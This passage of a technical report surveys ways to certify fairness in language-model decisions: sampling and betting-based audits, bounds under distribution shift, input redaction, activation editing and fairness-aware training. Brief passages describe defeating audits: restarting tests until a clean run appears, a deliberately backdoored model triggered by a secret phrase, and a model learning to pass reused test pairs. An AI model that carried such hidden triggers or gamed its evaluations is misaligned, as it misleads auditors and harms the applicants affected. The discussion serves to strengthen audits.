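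Nazeri and colleagues obtain a limit that holds with certainty, but it is a lower limit on the failure rate and covers only one prompt. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so if a search finds some harmful answers, the total probability of harm is at least the sum of their probabilities. For example, if two harmful answers have probabilities of 0.00003 and 0.00001, the failure rate is at least 4 in 100,000. The search does not have to be thorough, because missing a harmful answer only lowers the limit. In one experiment, 1,000 generated tokens gave a limit of about 6 in 10 million, where ordinary sampling gave zero.

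Such a result can show that a model is imperfect but never that it is safe. Adapting the method to fairness would also take some work. The search stops as soon as a partial answer is harmful, on the assumption that nothing later can make it harmless. That assumption fails for a difference between two answers, since the next sentence can remove the difference. Nazeri and colleagues leave extending the method from one prompt to a distribution of prompts to future work. For yes-or-no decisions, the search is unnecessary if the tester can read the probabilities directly.

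### Audits that can stop early

All the sample sizes above assume that the tester fixes the number of pairs in advance. Suppose a company wants to claim a violation rate of at most 1 percent, but its model's actual rate is 2 percent. A planned test of 299 pairs would find no violations only 0.24 percent of the time. But if the company starts again after every violation, it will eventually get 299 pairs in a row without one, after about 21,000 pairs on average. The certificate will look sound if the company publishes only that final run.

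Honest testers face a milder version of this problem, because they naturally want to stop as soon as the answer seems clear. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, developed a test that remains valid whenever the tester stops. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the system is unfair. In each round, the system makes one decision about a member of each group, $Y_0$ and $Y_1$, and the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

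$$1 + \lambda (Y_0 - Y_1)$$

The gambler chooses the stake $\lambda$ before seeing the decisions. If the average gap is zero, no choice of stakes makes a profit on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the wealth after every round and declare the system unfair once it reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the whole audit.

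Chugg and colleagues wrote about group fairness, where the two decisions concern different people, but the same bet works on counterfactual pairs. Let $Y_0$ be the decision for the White name and $Y_1$ the decision for the Black name, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". With a stake of 0.5, each flip in favour of the White name multiplies the wealth by 1.5, each flip in favour of the Black name halves it, and a matching pair leaves it unchanged. Eight flips in favour of the White name, with none the other way, bring the wealth to 25.6 and end the audit.

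The expected length of the audit grows roughly as $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the true gap, so small gaps take much longer to detect than large ones. The auditor can also test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance $\epsilon$ by making two bets, one in each direction, each with a target of 40. This test takes time roughly proportional to $1/(\Delta-\epsilon)^2$, so systems just over the tolerance take the longest to detect.

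Chugg and colleagues used credit, census and insurance data to compare the bet with an ordinary test repeated after each new batch. Without correction, the repeated test raised far too many false alarms. A correction reduced them but generally made the test slower than betting.

Finishing this audit without an alarm doesn't certify the model as fair. For that, the gambler has to bet the other way, against the claim that the violation rate is 1 percent or more. One suitable bet multiplies the wealth by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, after every clean pair and by 0.1 after every violation. The wealth reaches 20 after 332 clean pairs, compared with 299 for a planned test. In return for the extra 33 pairs, the auditor can check the result at any time and continue after a violation. With one violation along the way, the total rises to 587 pairs.

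*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses bets of this type but also lets the auditor choose each new case based on earlier results, which suits a search for contexts where a model does badly. One test used a language model that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent across 28 categories. The automated auditor was not given the categories, but it increasingly chose cases from the weak ones. In other experiments, some audits reached a sound conclusion after about 20 cases.

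An audit like this can't estimate the violation rate on the original distribution, because the auditor seeks out difficult cases. It can show that a weak spot exists, or that this auditor's strategy failed to find one. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed models that had weak spots. The researchers prove that, in the long run, a pass would show that a model has no weak spots only if the auditor is certain to find one whenever it exists. A company that audits its own hiring model has little incentive to search that thoroughly.

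## Why a bound may fail on inputs unlike those tested

A sampling certificate covers prompts that nobody has tried, as long as they come from the distribution that the tester sampled. Employers usually want a promise about other prompts as well. What a tester can promise depends on what "unseen" means:

| Meaning of "unseen" | Example for a hiring model | What a clean test supports |
|---|---|---|
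| A new draw from the test distribution | A combination of listed résumé, job and names that the tester didn't happen to draw | The certificate's own limit |
| A draw from a different distribution | A real applicant's résumé in the employer's own prompt | A weaker limit, if the tester knows that the two distributions are close |
| Any input at all | The one résumé on which the model is most unfair | No limit, unless the tester adds an assumption or controls more than the queries |

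Chaudhary and colleagues describe a procedure for certifying answers to medical questions. It draws a drug and two related diseases from the PrimeKG database, then generates a question about which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for patients with the other. The certificate covers every question the procedure could produce, including those it never drew, but not a patient's own account of her symptoms.

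### How much a shift can add

Let $P$ be the test distribution, $Q$ the deployment distribution, and $A$ the set of pairs on which the model commits a violation. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of pairs:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \max_S |P(S) - Q(S)|$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Since $A$ is one of the sets that the maximum ranges over,

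$$Q(A) \le P(A) + \text{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the violation rate on the test distribution is at most 1 percent and the total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions is 0.05, the rate in deployment is at most 6 percent. A model can come very close to that limit. Suppose 5 percent of an employer's applicants are changing careers and the tests included no such applicants. If the model commits a violation on every one of them and on 1 percent of the other applicants, the total rate is 5.95 percent.

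Another limit uses ratios. If no pair is more than $W$ times as likely in deployment as in testing, then adding up the probabilities of all the violations gives

$$Q(A) = \sum_{x \in A} Q(x) \le W \sum_{x \in A} P(x) = W \cdot P(A)$$

With a tested rate of 1 percent and $W = 10$, the limit is 10 percent. This bound is more useful than the one based on total variation distance when violations are very rare. If the tested rate is 0.01 percent, a ratio of 10 gives a limit of 0.1 percent, whereas a total variation distance of 0.05 still gives about 5 percent. But a single kind of prompt that the tests could never produce makes $W$ infinite, even if it hardly changes the total variation distance. A tester can account for such prompts separately. If they make up a share $u$ of deployment, and the ratio is at most $W$ for everything else, the limit is $u + W \cdot P(A)$. With $u$ at 2 percent, the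 limit in the first example rises from 10 to 12 percent.

In *COFT*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) apply a ratio bound to language models. Their software runs each prompt alongside a copy with the demographic words masked, and it allows only next tokens that are plausible under both. They calibrated it to allow the correct token at least 90 percent of the time. If no prompt is more than $\rho$ times as likely in use as in calibration, the software will exclude the correct token at most $\rho$ × 10 percent of the time.

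| Prompts | Estimated ratio | Guaranteed rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 1.0 | 90% | 91% |
| Different style | 1.3 | 87% | 88% |
| Different topics | 1.4 | 86% | 87% |

The measured rates are consistent with the bound, but the guarantee is about which tokens the software admits, so it doesn't limit the violation rate. The ratios are also estimated from samples, which can easily miss a rare prompt with a much higher ratio.

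### When the tests barely overlap with real use

The hiring test in the previous section drew its résumés from a list of 5,000. A real applicant's résumé is almost certainly not on that list, so its probability under the test distribution is zero. If the same is true of nearly every applicant, the total variation distance is close to 1 and $W$ is infinite. Both limits are then 100 percent or more, so any model satisfies them.

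The overlap can disappear even if the résumés are the same. If an employer adds a company description to every prompt, and no test prompt contained one, the two distributions share no prompts. Company details were among the additions that reopened gaps in the experiments by Karvonen and Marks, so it is appropriate that the bounds give no guarantee in this case.

For long prompts, the bound can be too loose to be useful even when the test and deployment distributions overlap. If a prompt has ten independent features, and each value of each feature is at most 1.5 times as likely in deployment as in testing, the ratio for the whole prompt can be as high as 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58. A rate of 1 percent in testing then gives a limit of 58 percent in deployment. With twelve features, the limit is above 100 percent.

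A tester can get more useful figures by comparing broad categories instead of whole texts. If nursing jobs make up 10 percent of the test pairs and 30 percent of the deployment pairs, the ratio for nursing is 3. But this works only if the model fails equally often on tested and real pairs within each category, and an invented nurse's résumé may be much tidier than a real one. Building the test pairs from a random sample of the employer's own prompts is safer because the two distributions then start out close together.

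A model can stay within a bound even when the bound is no longer guaranteed. *CARE* (2026) describes software that limits how often a language model leaves important facts out of medical summaries. The researchers set its thresholds on one collection of documents and tried them on others, where the formal guarantee no longer applied. In 19 of 20 transfers, the failure rate stayed within the 15 percent target, and in the other it was 15.5 percent. The failure rate on the original documents had been well below the target, which left room for it to rise. An employer's model might also stay within its bound on new inputs, but the employer would need new tests to find out.

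### Proven limits for classifiers

Researchers have derived sharper bounds for classifiers that sort people into categories, such as creditworthy or not, but these bounds apply to group measures of fairness rather than paired tests.

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, ask how far the gap in approval rates between two groups can grow when a classifier is used on a new population. One of their results assumes *covariate shift*, in which people's records may change but the relationship between a record and the true outcome stays the same within each group. Let $\omega_g(x)$ be the number of times as likely record $x$ is among members of group $g$ in the new population as in the old one, and let $\beta_g$ be the group's old approval rate. Then

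$$\text{new gap} \le \text{old gap} + \sum_g \sqrt{\beta_g (1-\beta_g)\, \text{Var}(\omega_g)}$$

The change in a group's approval rate equals the covariance between approval and $\omega_g$, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. Suppose the classifier approves about half of each group, so approval has a standard deviation of about 0.5, and $\omega_g$ has a standard deviation of 0.2. Each group's approval rate could then change by up to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. If the two rates move in opposite directions, a gap of 2 percentage points could grow to 22.

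For a paired test, the same reasoning limits the violation rate in deployment. If the tested rate is 1 percent and the ratio between deployment and test probabilities has a standard deviation of 1, the limit is about 11 percent. Because this version uses the variance of the ratio instead of its maximum, a few rare prompts with high ratios raise the limit less.

Chen and colleagues checked their bounds on about 1.6 million American census records. The classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the researchers compared the results for men and women. When they moved a classifier from one state to another, the covariate-shift bound was useful only for some approval thresholds. For changes within a state between 2014 and 2018, they used a bound that assumes *label shift*, in which the share of high earners may change but the mix of records among high earners, and among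 everyone else, stays the same. That bound overestimated the real change but had the right order of magnitude. The two bounds can't simply be combined for a population that changes in both ways.

Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, limit a classifier's average error instead. Their limit covers every population that is within a chosen distance of the training data and in which each group has the same share of truly qualified people. In one version, only the sizes of the subgroups may change, where a subgroup might be qualified women or unqualified men. If subgroup $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the training data, a share $q_i$ of the new population and an error rate $E_i$, the limit is the largest possible value of

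$$\sum_i q_i E_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i} \ge 1 - \rho^2$$

together with the condition on qualified shares. The number $\rho$ is the largest allowed *Hellinger distance*, another measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Suppose there are four subgroups of equal size, and the classifier is wrong about 25 percent of qualified women and 5 percent of everyone else, for an average error of 10 percent. With $\rho = 0.2$, the worst allowed population is about 48 percent qualified women, and its average error is 14.7 percent. Kang and colleagues prove that this limit is *tight*, meaning that some allowed population reaches it. If the records within each subgroup may also change, their limit still holds but is no longer tight. Their experiments used small networks, with two hidden layers of 20 units each.

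An employer applying either result to a language model that screens applicants would need to know how far each group's prompts in deployment differ from those in testing. Kang's result also requires knowing which applicants were truly qualified. Neither result works when the two sets of prompts don't overlap, because the variance and the Hellinger distance both compare the probabilities of the same inputs in testing and deployment.

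Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, avoid that problem by using the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far one would have to move the inputs to turn one distribution into the other. Two distributions can be close in this sense even if no input appears in both. However, someone has to define the distance between two inputs, which is fairly easy for ages or incomes but much harder for résumés.

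### Why queries alone cannot cover every input

An applicant may not be satisfied with a low violation rate and may want a promise that covers every possible prompt. Queries alone can't support one, for the following reasons:

1. A tester can send only finitely many prompts, which leaves some counterfactual pairs untested.
2. The tester sees the model's answers but not its internal workings.
3. The tester assumes nothing about how the answers to untested prompts relate to the answers to tested ones.
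4. For any model that passes, there could therefore be another that gives the same answers to every tested prompt but accepts Emily and rejects Lakisha on some untested pair.
5. The tester would have exactly the same evidence about both models, so any method that certified the fair one would also certify the unfair one.

Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't help, because both models would give the same answers at every step. Choosing prompts at random helps very little. If a model is unfair on just one of the 400 billion pairs in the hiring test, a million random draws will miss that pair 99.9998 percent of the time. This doesn't contradict the sampling certificates, because the model's violation rate is far below any limit a tester would claim.

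A developer could build such a model deliberately by making it respond to a secret phrase. Ordinary training can also make a model sensitive to particular wordings, as the reworded harmful requests in the previous section showed. Passing a test can't rule out hidden unfairness, though this argument doesn't show that it is likely.

A bound can't fail on untested inputs if the tester can try every input. Suppose applicants fill in an online form with five questions and six possible answers to each, and the software adds one of two names. That makes 15,552 prompts, which a tester could send in an afternoon. If the form also has a box for free text, the tester can't try every prompt and has to assume something about untested inputs, examine the model's internals, or change what the model receives.

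### Assuming that similar inputs get similar answers

The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed such an assumption as a definition of fairness. Under *individual fairness*, a model must treat similar people similarly. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, describe the requirement as Lipschitz continuity, a mathematical limit on how fast the output can change:

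$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L \cdot d(x, y)$$

Here $f$ is the output, such as the probability of a "yes", $d(x, y)$ is the distance between two inputs, and $L$ is the largest change allowed per unit of distance.

A limit on how much the fairness gap can change between similar prompts would let a tester draw conclusions about untested ones. Suppose the gap can change by at most 0.01 for each word that changes in a résumé. If a tester measures a gap of 0.02 on one résumé, the gap on any version that differs in up to three words is at most 0.05. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that single test would cover about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> versions of a 300-token résumé that differ in up to three tokens, but nearly all of them would be near-copies of the original or gibberish. Another applicant's résumé might differ in 100 words. The limit would then be 1.02, which rules nothing out because the gap cannot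 exceed 1.

Finding $L$ is also a problem. Queries can show that the gap changed by at most 0.01 per word in the cases tried, but another case might change it faster. Any estimate from queries is therefore a lower limit on the true value, but the tester needs an upper limit. If the output is a plain "yes" or "no", it jumps from one to the other at some point, so even a tiny edit can have the largest possible effect.

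The hardest part is choosing the distance. If it counts changed words, "has a criminal record" and "has no criminal record" are almost identical, while two descriptions of the same job can be far apart. A suitable distance should reflect what matters to the decision. For a hiring model, résumés that differ only in the name should be at distance zero, but for a question about cancer screening, a difference in sex should count. Choosing a distance therefore involves the same disputed judgments as deciding which pairs should match. Anthis and colleagues add that no single measure of similarity clearly suits all the populations and tasks people use language models for.

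### Verifying the model from the inside

Someone who has the model's internal numbers, called weights, can calculate limits on its output for a whole set of inputs at once. One method starts with a range of values for each input and works out the resulting range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. If the final ranges rule out a change in the answer, the result holds for every input in the set, tested or not.

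These ranges quickly become too wide to be useful. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but a method that treats the two terms separately gives a range of −1 to 1. This excess width grows from layer to layer. If each layer doubled it, 30 layers would multiply it by about a billion.

Exact methods avoid the excess by splitting the problem into cases by which units are active. The networks in Kang's experiments had 40 hidden units, which allow up to 2<sup>40</sup> (about a trillion) combinations. Good algorithms can rule out most of these without checking each one. But a large language model can have hundreds of thousands of hidden units and uses them again at every token, so this type of verification hasn't scaled from small classifiers to models of that size.

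A developer can instead design the training so that it provides a guarantee. In *FairDP* (Tran, Fioretto and colleagues, 2023), the developer trains a copy of a binary classifier on each group's data, limits the influence of each group, adds random noise and averages the copies. Because the size of the noise is known, the developer can calculate upper and lower limits on the chance of a favourable decision, and from these a limit on the gap between groups. On standard data sets, the method reduced performance by less than 4 percent on average compared with earlier methods. The guarantee covers only the difference between group averages, so the classifier could still treat a particular person unfairly. Only the organization that trains the model can use the method.

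### Removing the attribute before the model sees it

The most practical worst-case guarantee comes from changing the input. Suppose a program replaces every applicant's name with "the applicant" before the model receives the résumé. Two prompts that differ only in the name then become the same text. If $r$ is the program and $f$ is the model, then

$$r(x) = r(x') \quad \Rightarrow \quad f(r(x)) = f(r(x'))$$

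Apart from noise in how the model produces answers, the two decisions must match for every such pair, including untested ones. Proving this requires only a check that the program works, with no queries to the model.

That check is easy if the name has its own field on a form, but harder if it can appear anywhere in a cover letter, including in an email address or a quotation from a former manager. If the program misses a name in one résumé out of 500, the guarantee doesn't cover that résumé. The tester has to estimate the program's error rate by sampling. Fayyazi and colleagues, whose method also depends on finding demographic words, acknowledge that their detectors can miss indirect cues and deliberate rewording.

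Even a perfect program protects only against the signals it removes. A college, a club or a style of writing may still suggest the applicant's race or gender. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT, Claude and other models readily guessed people's personal characteristics from their Reddit profiles. They also discuss the Apple Card, launched in 2019. Married couples noticed that the wives received much lower credit limits than their husbands, and Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not make decisions based on gender. That could be true even if other information had acted as a substitute for gender.

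Removal can also destroy information that the model needs. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who found a trip to South America easy because she had grown up in Portugal. If "Portugal" is removed, a reader can't tell that she might have visited Brazil and spoken Portuguese there. Such a loss is harmless in most hiring decisions, but without a patient's sex, a medical model would give worse advice about cancer screening.

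### Whether a fair language model is impossible

Anthis and colleagues go further and argue that no general-purpose language model can be fair under the established technical definitions. Their main arguments are that training text contains too much information about race, gender and similar characteristics for a model to be unaware of them, that different uses and populations require different kinds of fairness, and that combining fair models doesn't necessarily produce a fair system.

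The argument about training text is convincing for the model as a whole, but it doesn't undermine the guarantee from removing names. That guarantee requires only that the model not receive the name when it makes a particular decision. Even a model that has learned a great deal about race can't distinguish Emily's résumé from Lakisha's if they differ only in the names and the names have been removed.

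Lechner and colleagues proved in 2021 that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the data distributions it might be used on. This is a serious obstacle for group measures. A rule that approves anyone with five unbroken years of work approves both groups at equal rates in a city where half of each group has such a record, but at unequal rates in a city where the shares are 60 and 30 percent. A paired test that changes only the name avoids this problem, because a model that ignores names passes in both cities. Models that are fair in this narrow sense on every input therefore exist, but it is hard to prove from queries that a given model is one of them.

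Their argument about uses is stronger. A lender should ignore a customer's gender, but a model helping someone write an email about a conflict at work may need to consider gender. A single rule for handling gender would make the model unfair in the first task or less useful in the second. This is a reason not to issue one fairness certificate for a general-purpose model, but a company can still certify its loan software separately.

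Two models that each pass a fairness test can still be unfair when combined if the test allows small differences. Suppose one model summarizes résumés and another scores the summaries. If the summaries for Emily and Lakisha are identical, the scores must be identical too. But if the first model's test allows small differences, the model could pass while describing Emily as "skilled" and Lakisha as "helpful". The second model could ignore names, and so pass its own test, but score Lakisha lower because it gives "skilled" a higher score than "helpful". Testing the whole system with the original pair of résumés would reveal this.

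Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that the results of a formal analysis would depend on its assumptions. They also recommend evaluating models in specific contexts, which would make little sense if fairness were impossible in all of them. The paper is best understood as an argument against calling a general-purpose model fair without saying for what task, for whom and by which measure.

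Resnik (2025) claims in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that harmful biases inevitably follow from how these models are currently designed. If that is right, developers should not expect a violation rate of zero. But the rate for a particular task could still be 10 percent or one in a million, and a certificate can distinguish between those.

### When the model changes

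A certificate stops being valid when the model changes, even if the prompts stay the same. With the same prompts before and after an update, the total variation distance is 0 and the largest ratio is 1, so the bounds for shifted distributions would leave the tested rate unchanged. These bounds assume that the set of violations $A$ is fixed, but an update can change it completely. In the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, for example, most of the later models reversed GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for White names.

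A tester can bound the violation rate of an updated model, but only with new measurements. If the new model's answers to a pair are a violation, either the old model's answers were too or at least one of the two answers has changed. The new violation rate is therefore at most the old rate plus the share of pairs on which an answer changed. If the old rate was at most 1 percent and answers changed on 3 percent of pairs, the new rate is at most 4 percent. Estimating that share requires a fresh random sample of pairs, and a tester who has one may as well measure the new violation rate directly.

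The tester can reuse the old pairs only if the developer didn't use them in making the new model. Otherwise, the model may have learned to pass the test on those pairs without becoming fairer on others. Changes to the company's instructions, the temperature or the software that prepares the prompts can also alter the answers, so a certificate needs to list these along with the exact model version.

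Monitoring a model in use may not reveal a change quickly. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that answer only when they are likely enough to be right. When the researchers changed the correct outcomes but not the inputs, comparing old and new inputs gave no information about how to adjust the system. Readjusting it with newly labelled examples restored its precision after a 5 percent change but roughly halved the share of requests it answered. After a 10 percent change, the readjusted system stopped answering. Monitoring with 2,000 test requests detected a 2.5 percent change only 11.3 percent of the time.

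## Changing the model so that fairness carries over

Removing names from a prompt helps only with signals that a program can find. A developer might instead try to make the model ignore race or gender wherever they appear, even in contexts nobody has tested. Researchers have tried editing a model's internal activity, changing its training and controlling how it produces each answer.

### Editing the model's internal activity

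Each layer of a language model represents every token in a prompt as a list of numbers, called an *activation*. This list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in that space, with prompts about women lying further one way along it and prompts about men further the other.

Karvonen and Marks used these directions to correct the gaps that appeared when they added company details to hiring prompts. They did the following at each layer:

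1. They ran the model on the synthetic decision prompts behind DiscrimEval and averaged the activations for each of two groups, such as Black and White people.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its usual spread, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gave a direction $u$.
3. They located each group's average along $u$ and took the midpoint, $b$.
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation $v$ to that midpoint:

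$$v' = v - (\langle v, u \rangle - b)\,u$$

Here $\langle v, u \rangle$ is the activation's position along the direction. If the two averages lie at 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2. An activation at 2.8 moves back by 0.8 to the midpoint, and its position in every other direction stays the same. Setting the position to zero is simpler, but in early trials it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

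Karvonen and Marks derived the directions from short synthetic prompts and tested them on real résumés with details about Meta or General Motors. In four open models, the edit reduced gaps of up to 11 percentage points to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all. They contrast this with earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, whose edits removed about half the bias and worked poorly when the prompt template changed.

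The edit had some drawbacks. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, measures general ability. The acceptance rates are for the realistic hiring prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
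| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. The largest average gap in their experiments was about 12 points, so raising the disfavoured group to the favoured group's level would add only about 6 points to the overall rate. The edit must also have made this model more lenient, which an employer would notice. With the simple prompts, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

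For a single direction, the formula guarantees that any two prompts end up at the same position along it, whatever the context, but the decisions could still differ because the rest of the activation may carry information about race. Anderson and colleagues explain that models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so an attribute can be spread over several directions, and a measured direction can include unrelated information. The results are also average gaps, which could hide flips that cancel out. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a commercial model can't use it.

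### Why ordinary training widened the gap

Demir and colleagues tried to stop bias from growing during training. They used 10,000 prompts that didn't mention people to teach Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, to follow requests. The resulting model treated groups similarly, but its answers were unhelpful.

They then applied GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. After 1,000 steps, the model gave much better answers to general questions, but the gap between groups on DiscrimEval had widened, and the model was less accurate on questions for which equal treatment was correct. When a user asked how to help "black grandma" choose a Medicare plan, the trained model advised "culturally competent" support and a search for a "Black Medicare navigator", but it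 gave no such advice for "white grandma".

The reward model was part of the cause. The size of its preference for prompts that mention a white or male person depended on which prompt the answer had been written for:

| Answers originally written for | Average advantage under the white or male prompt |
|---|---|
| White person | 0.331 |
| Black person | 0.153 |
| Man | 0.379 |
| Woman | 0.088 |

For race, the two figures average 0.24, which is a constant preference for white prompts. Half their difference, 0.09, is the bonus an answer receives under the prompt it was written for. For gender, this bonus is about 0.15.

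The constant preference raises all 16 scores for a prompt by the same amount, so it can't affect GRPO. The bonus can affect GRPO because it adds more to the scores of answers that are more tailored to the group in the prompt. GRPO also never compares the answers to the two prompts in a pair, so nothing in the training discourages the model from answering the two prompts more and more differently.

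### Comparing both sets of answers under one prompt

Demir and colleagues tried four remedies, training each model only on invariant pairs, where both people should get the same advice. *Response Matching* penalizes differences between the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts. *Reward Symmetrization* gives each answer the average of its scores under both prompts, after swapping the demographic words. Averaging can hide a large difference, since an answer that scores 10 and 2 beats one that scores 5 and 5. One model trained this way gave a man a plain comparison of fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages, but told a woman that women often prefer fixed rates.

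*Reward Expectation Matching* penalizes any difference between the average scores of the two sets of answers. Its weakness is the constant preference, which *Transformed Reward Expectation Matching* cancels by scoring both sets under the same prompt. Let $x$ be the woman's prompt, $y$ an answer to it, $x'$ and $y'$ the man's prompt and answer, and $\tau$ a program that swaps words such as "he" and "she". If $r$ is the reward and $E$ an average over answers, the penalty is

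$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(E[r(x,y)] - E[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E[r(x',y')] - E[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

Suppose the woman's answers average 5.0 under her prompt and the man's average 5.8 under his, but his prompt adds 0.3 to the score of any answer. A direct comparison gives a gap of 0.8. When the program rewrites the man's answers for a woman and the reward model scores them under her prompt, they average 5.5. The answers themselves therefore account for 0.5 of the gap.

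Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely for the woman and less likely for the man. The model could close the gap by giving the man worse advice. That probably wasn't the main effect, because its answers to prompts that mentioned nobody scored about as well as after ordinary training.

Three judge models gave Transformed Reward Expectation Matching the highest free-text ratings. Response Matching did well on the multiple-choice and yes-or-no benchmarks but much worse in free text. A model trained with Response Matching listed tasks such as managing risk when asked about the role of a male change management executive. For a female executive, it added promoting gender inclusion throughout the company. Yet the average divergence between its next-token probabilities under the two prompts was 0.007, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average gives little weight to the few tokens at which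 the answers diverge, but each answer then continues from its own text, so the difference can grow in free text but not in a one-word answer.

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering was even less informative. The model showed less bias on the benchmark's ambiguous questions after ordinary training than before, even though judges rated its free-text answers worse on all four criteria.

The judges' ratings have weaknesses too. Each judge saw one answer at a time and had to imagine how the model would have answered for the other group. Agreement between judges, corrected for chance, was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Averaging over many answers reduces the noise but doesn't remove errors that all three judges share.

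No method restored the starting model's invariance. Each slowed the growth of bias, but the reward model still scored tailored answers higher, and the penalty only partly offset this. Doubling the penalty's strength narrowed the DiscrimEval gap further but lowered the reward and the judges' ratings. Some of the original invariance may have come from the model's unhelpfulness, since vague answers tend to differ less.

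Demir and colleagues also trained models on a mixture that included prompts for which the answers should differ between groups. The free-text ratings were still better than after ordinary training, but the DiscrimEval gap was just as large. The improvement therefore didn't carry over to yes-or-no decisions, which matter more to an employer. The model trained with the transformed penalty also answered fewer questions correctly when the right answer was to treat groups differently.

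This method provides no guarantee for new prompts. Even a penalty of zero would show only that the average scores matched on the training prompts. The swapping program also leaves names unchanged, so the penalty is better suited to advice that depends on a stated gender than to advice that depends on a name.

### Limiting how much fairness training can destroy

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) starts with the reward model instead. The reward model assigns a probability to the answer people preferred, and the method requires the average of this probability to be nearly equal across groups, such as men and women. One version of the requirement is called "counterfactual fairness", but it compares, for example, men and women of the same age, and doesn't use paired prompts.

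A reward model could meet this requirement by matching people's preferences equally often for both sexes, yet still score technical advice higher for men and reassurance higher for women. It would then train a language model to treat men and women differently.

Choi and colleagues also limit how much less fair a language model can become during fine-tuning. If $\Delta$ is the gap between groups and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new model from the old one, then

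$$\Delta_{\text{new}} \le \Delta_{\text{old}} + \sqrt{2D}$$

If the divergence is at most $D$ for each group, measured with natural logarithms, then by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any outcome changes by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ in each group. The gap between two groups' rates grows most when one rate rises by that amount and the other falls by it, which adds $2\sqrt{D/2} = \sqrt{2D}$ to the gap.

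| Divergence | Largest possible increase in the gap |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 2 points |
| 0.02 | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 100 points |

The limit quickly becomes useless as answers get longer, because an answer's divergence is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. A 300-token answer reaches 0.5 with an average of less than 0.002 per token. The limit is more useful for one-word decisions after light fine-tuning, but it applies only to prompts where the old model's gap is known. If adding a company description to the prompt gave the old model an 11-point gap, the new model could have that gap too.

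According to a further theorem in the paper, a language model trained with the fairer reward model is at least as fair as one trained with an ordinary reward model, apart from a small error. The argument is that a fairer reward can't lead to a less fair result if the rest of the training is the same. This seems doubtful for paired tests, because men and women can get different advice even when agreement with people's preferences is equal.

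In the main experiments, the researchers mostly used the reward model to choose among existing answers rather than to train a language model, so the results don't settle the matter. With Gemma-2-2B, choosing answers this way reduced the bias score on ambiguous multiple-choice questions from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy fell by less than a point.

### Rewriting the prompt with a random attribute

A company that can't retrain or edit a model can still change how it uses the model. Cotta and Maddison (2025), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, propose a standard called *stratified invariance*. It sorts people into strata by some measurement $S$, such as whether they are qualified for a job, and requires the attribute to have no effect on the distribution of answers within each stratum. For any attribute values $a$ and $a'$, answer $y$ and stratum $s$,

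$$\Pr[\hat{Y}(a) = y \mid S = s] = \Pr[\hat{Y}(a') = y \mid S = s]$$

Suppose a model accepts 80 of 100 qualified applicants when all have White names and 80 when all have Black names. It meets the standard in that stratum. But it might accept 10 applicants only with a White name and another 10 only with a Black name, which makes the flip rate 20 percent. Finer strata make the standard stricter. If $S$ includes everything else that affects the answer, each person must get the same answer regardless of the attribute.

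To encourage this property, Cotta and Maddison use a procedure called *out-of-context prompting*:

1. The language model rewrites the text to hide the person's gender, or whichever attribute is at issue.
2. The software picks a gender at random, and the model writes it into the text.
3. The model answers the question using the new text.
4. The software repeats these steps, usually three times in the experiments, and takes the majority answer.

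The original gender can then affect the answer only through traces that remain after the rewriting. In the first two steps, the model also receives $S$ as background information that it must not disclose.

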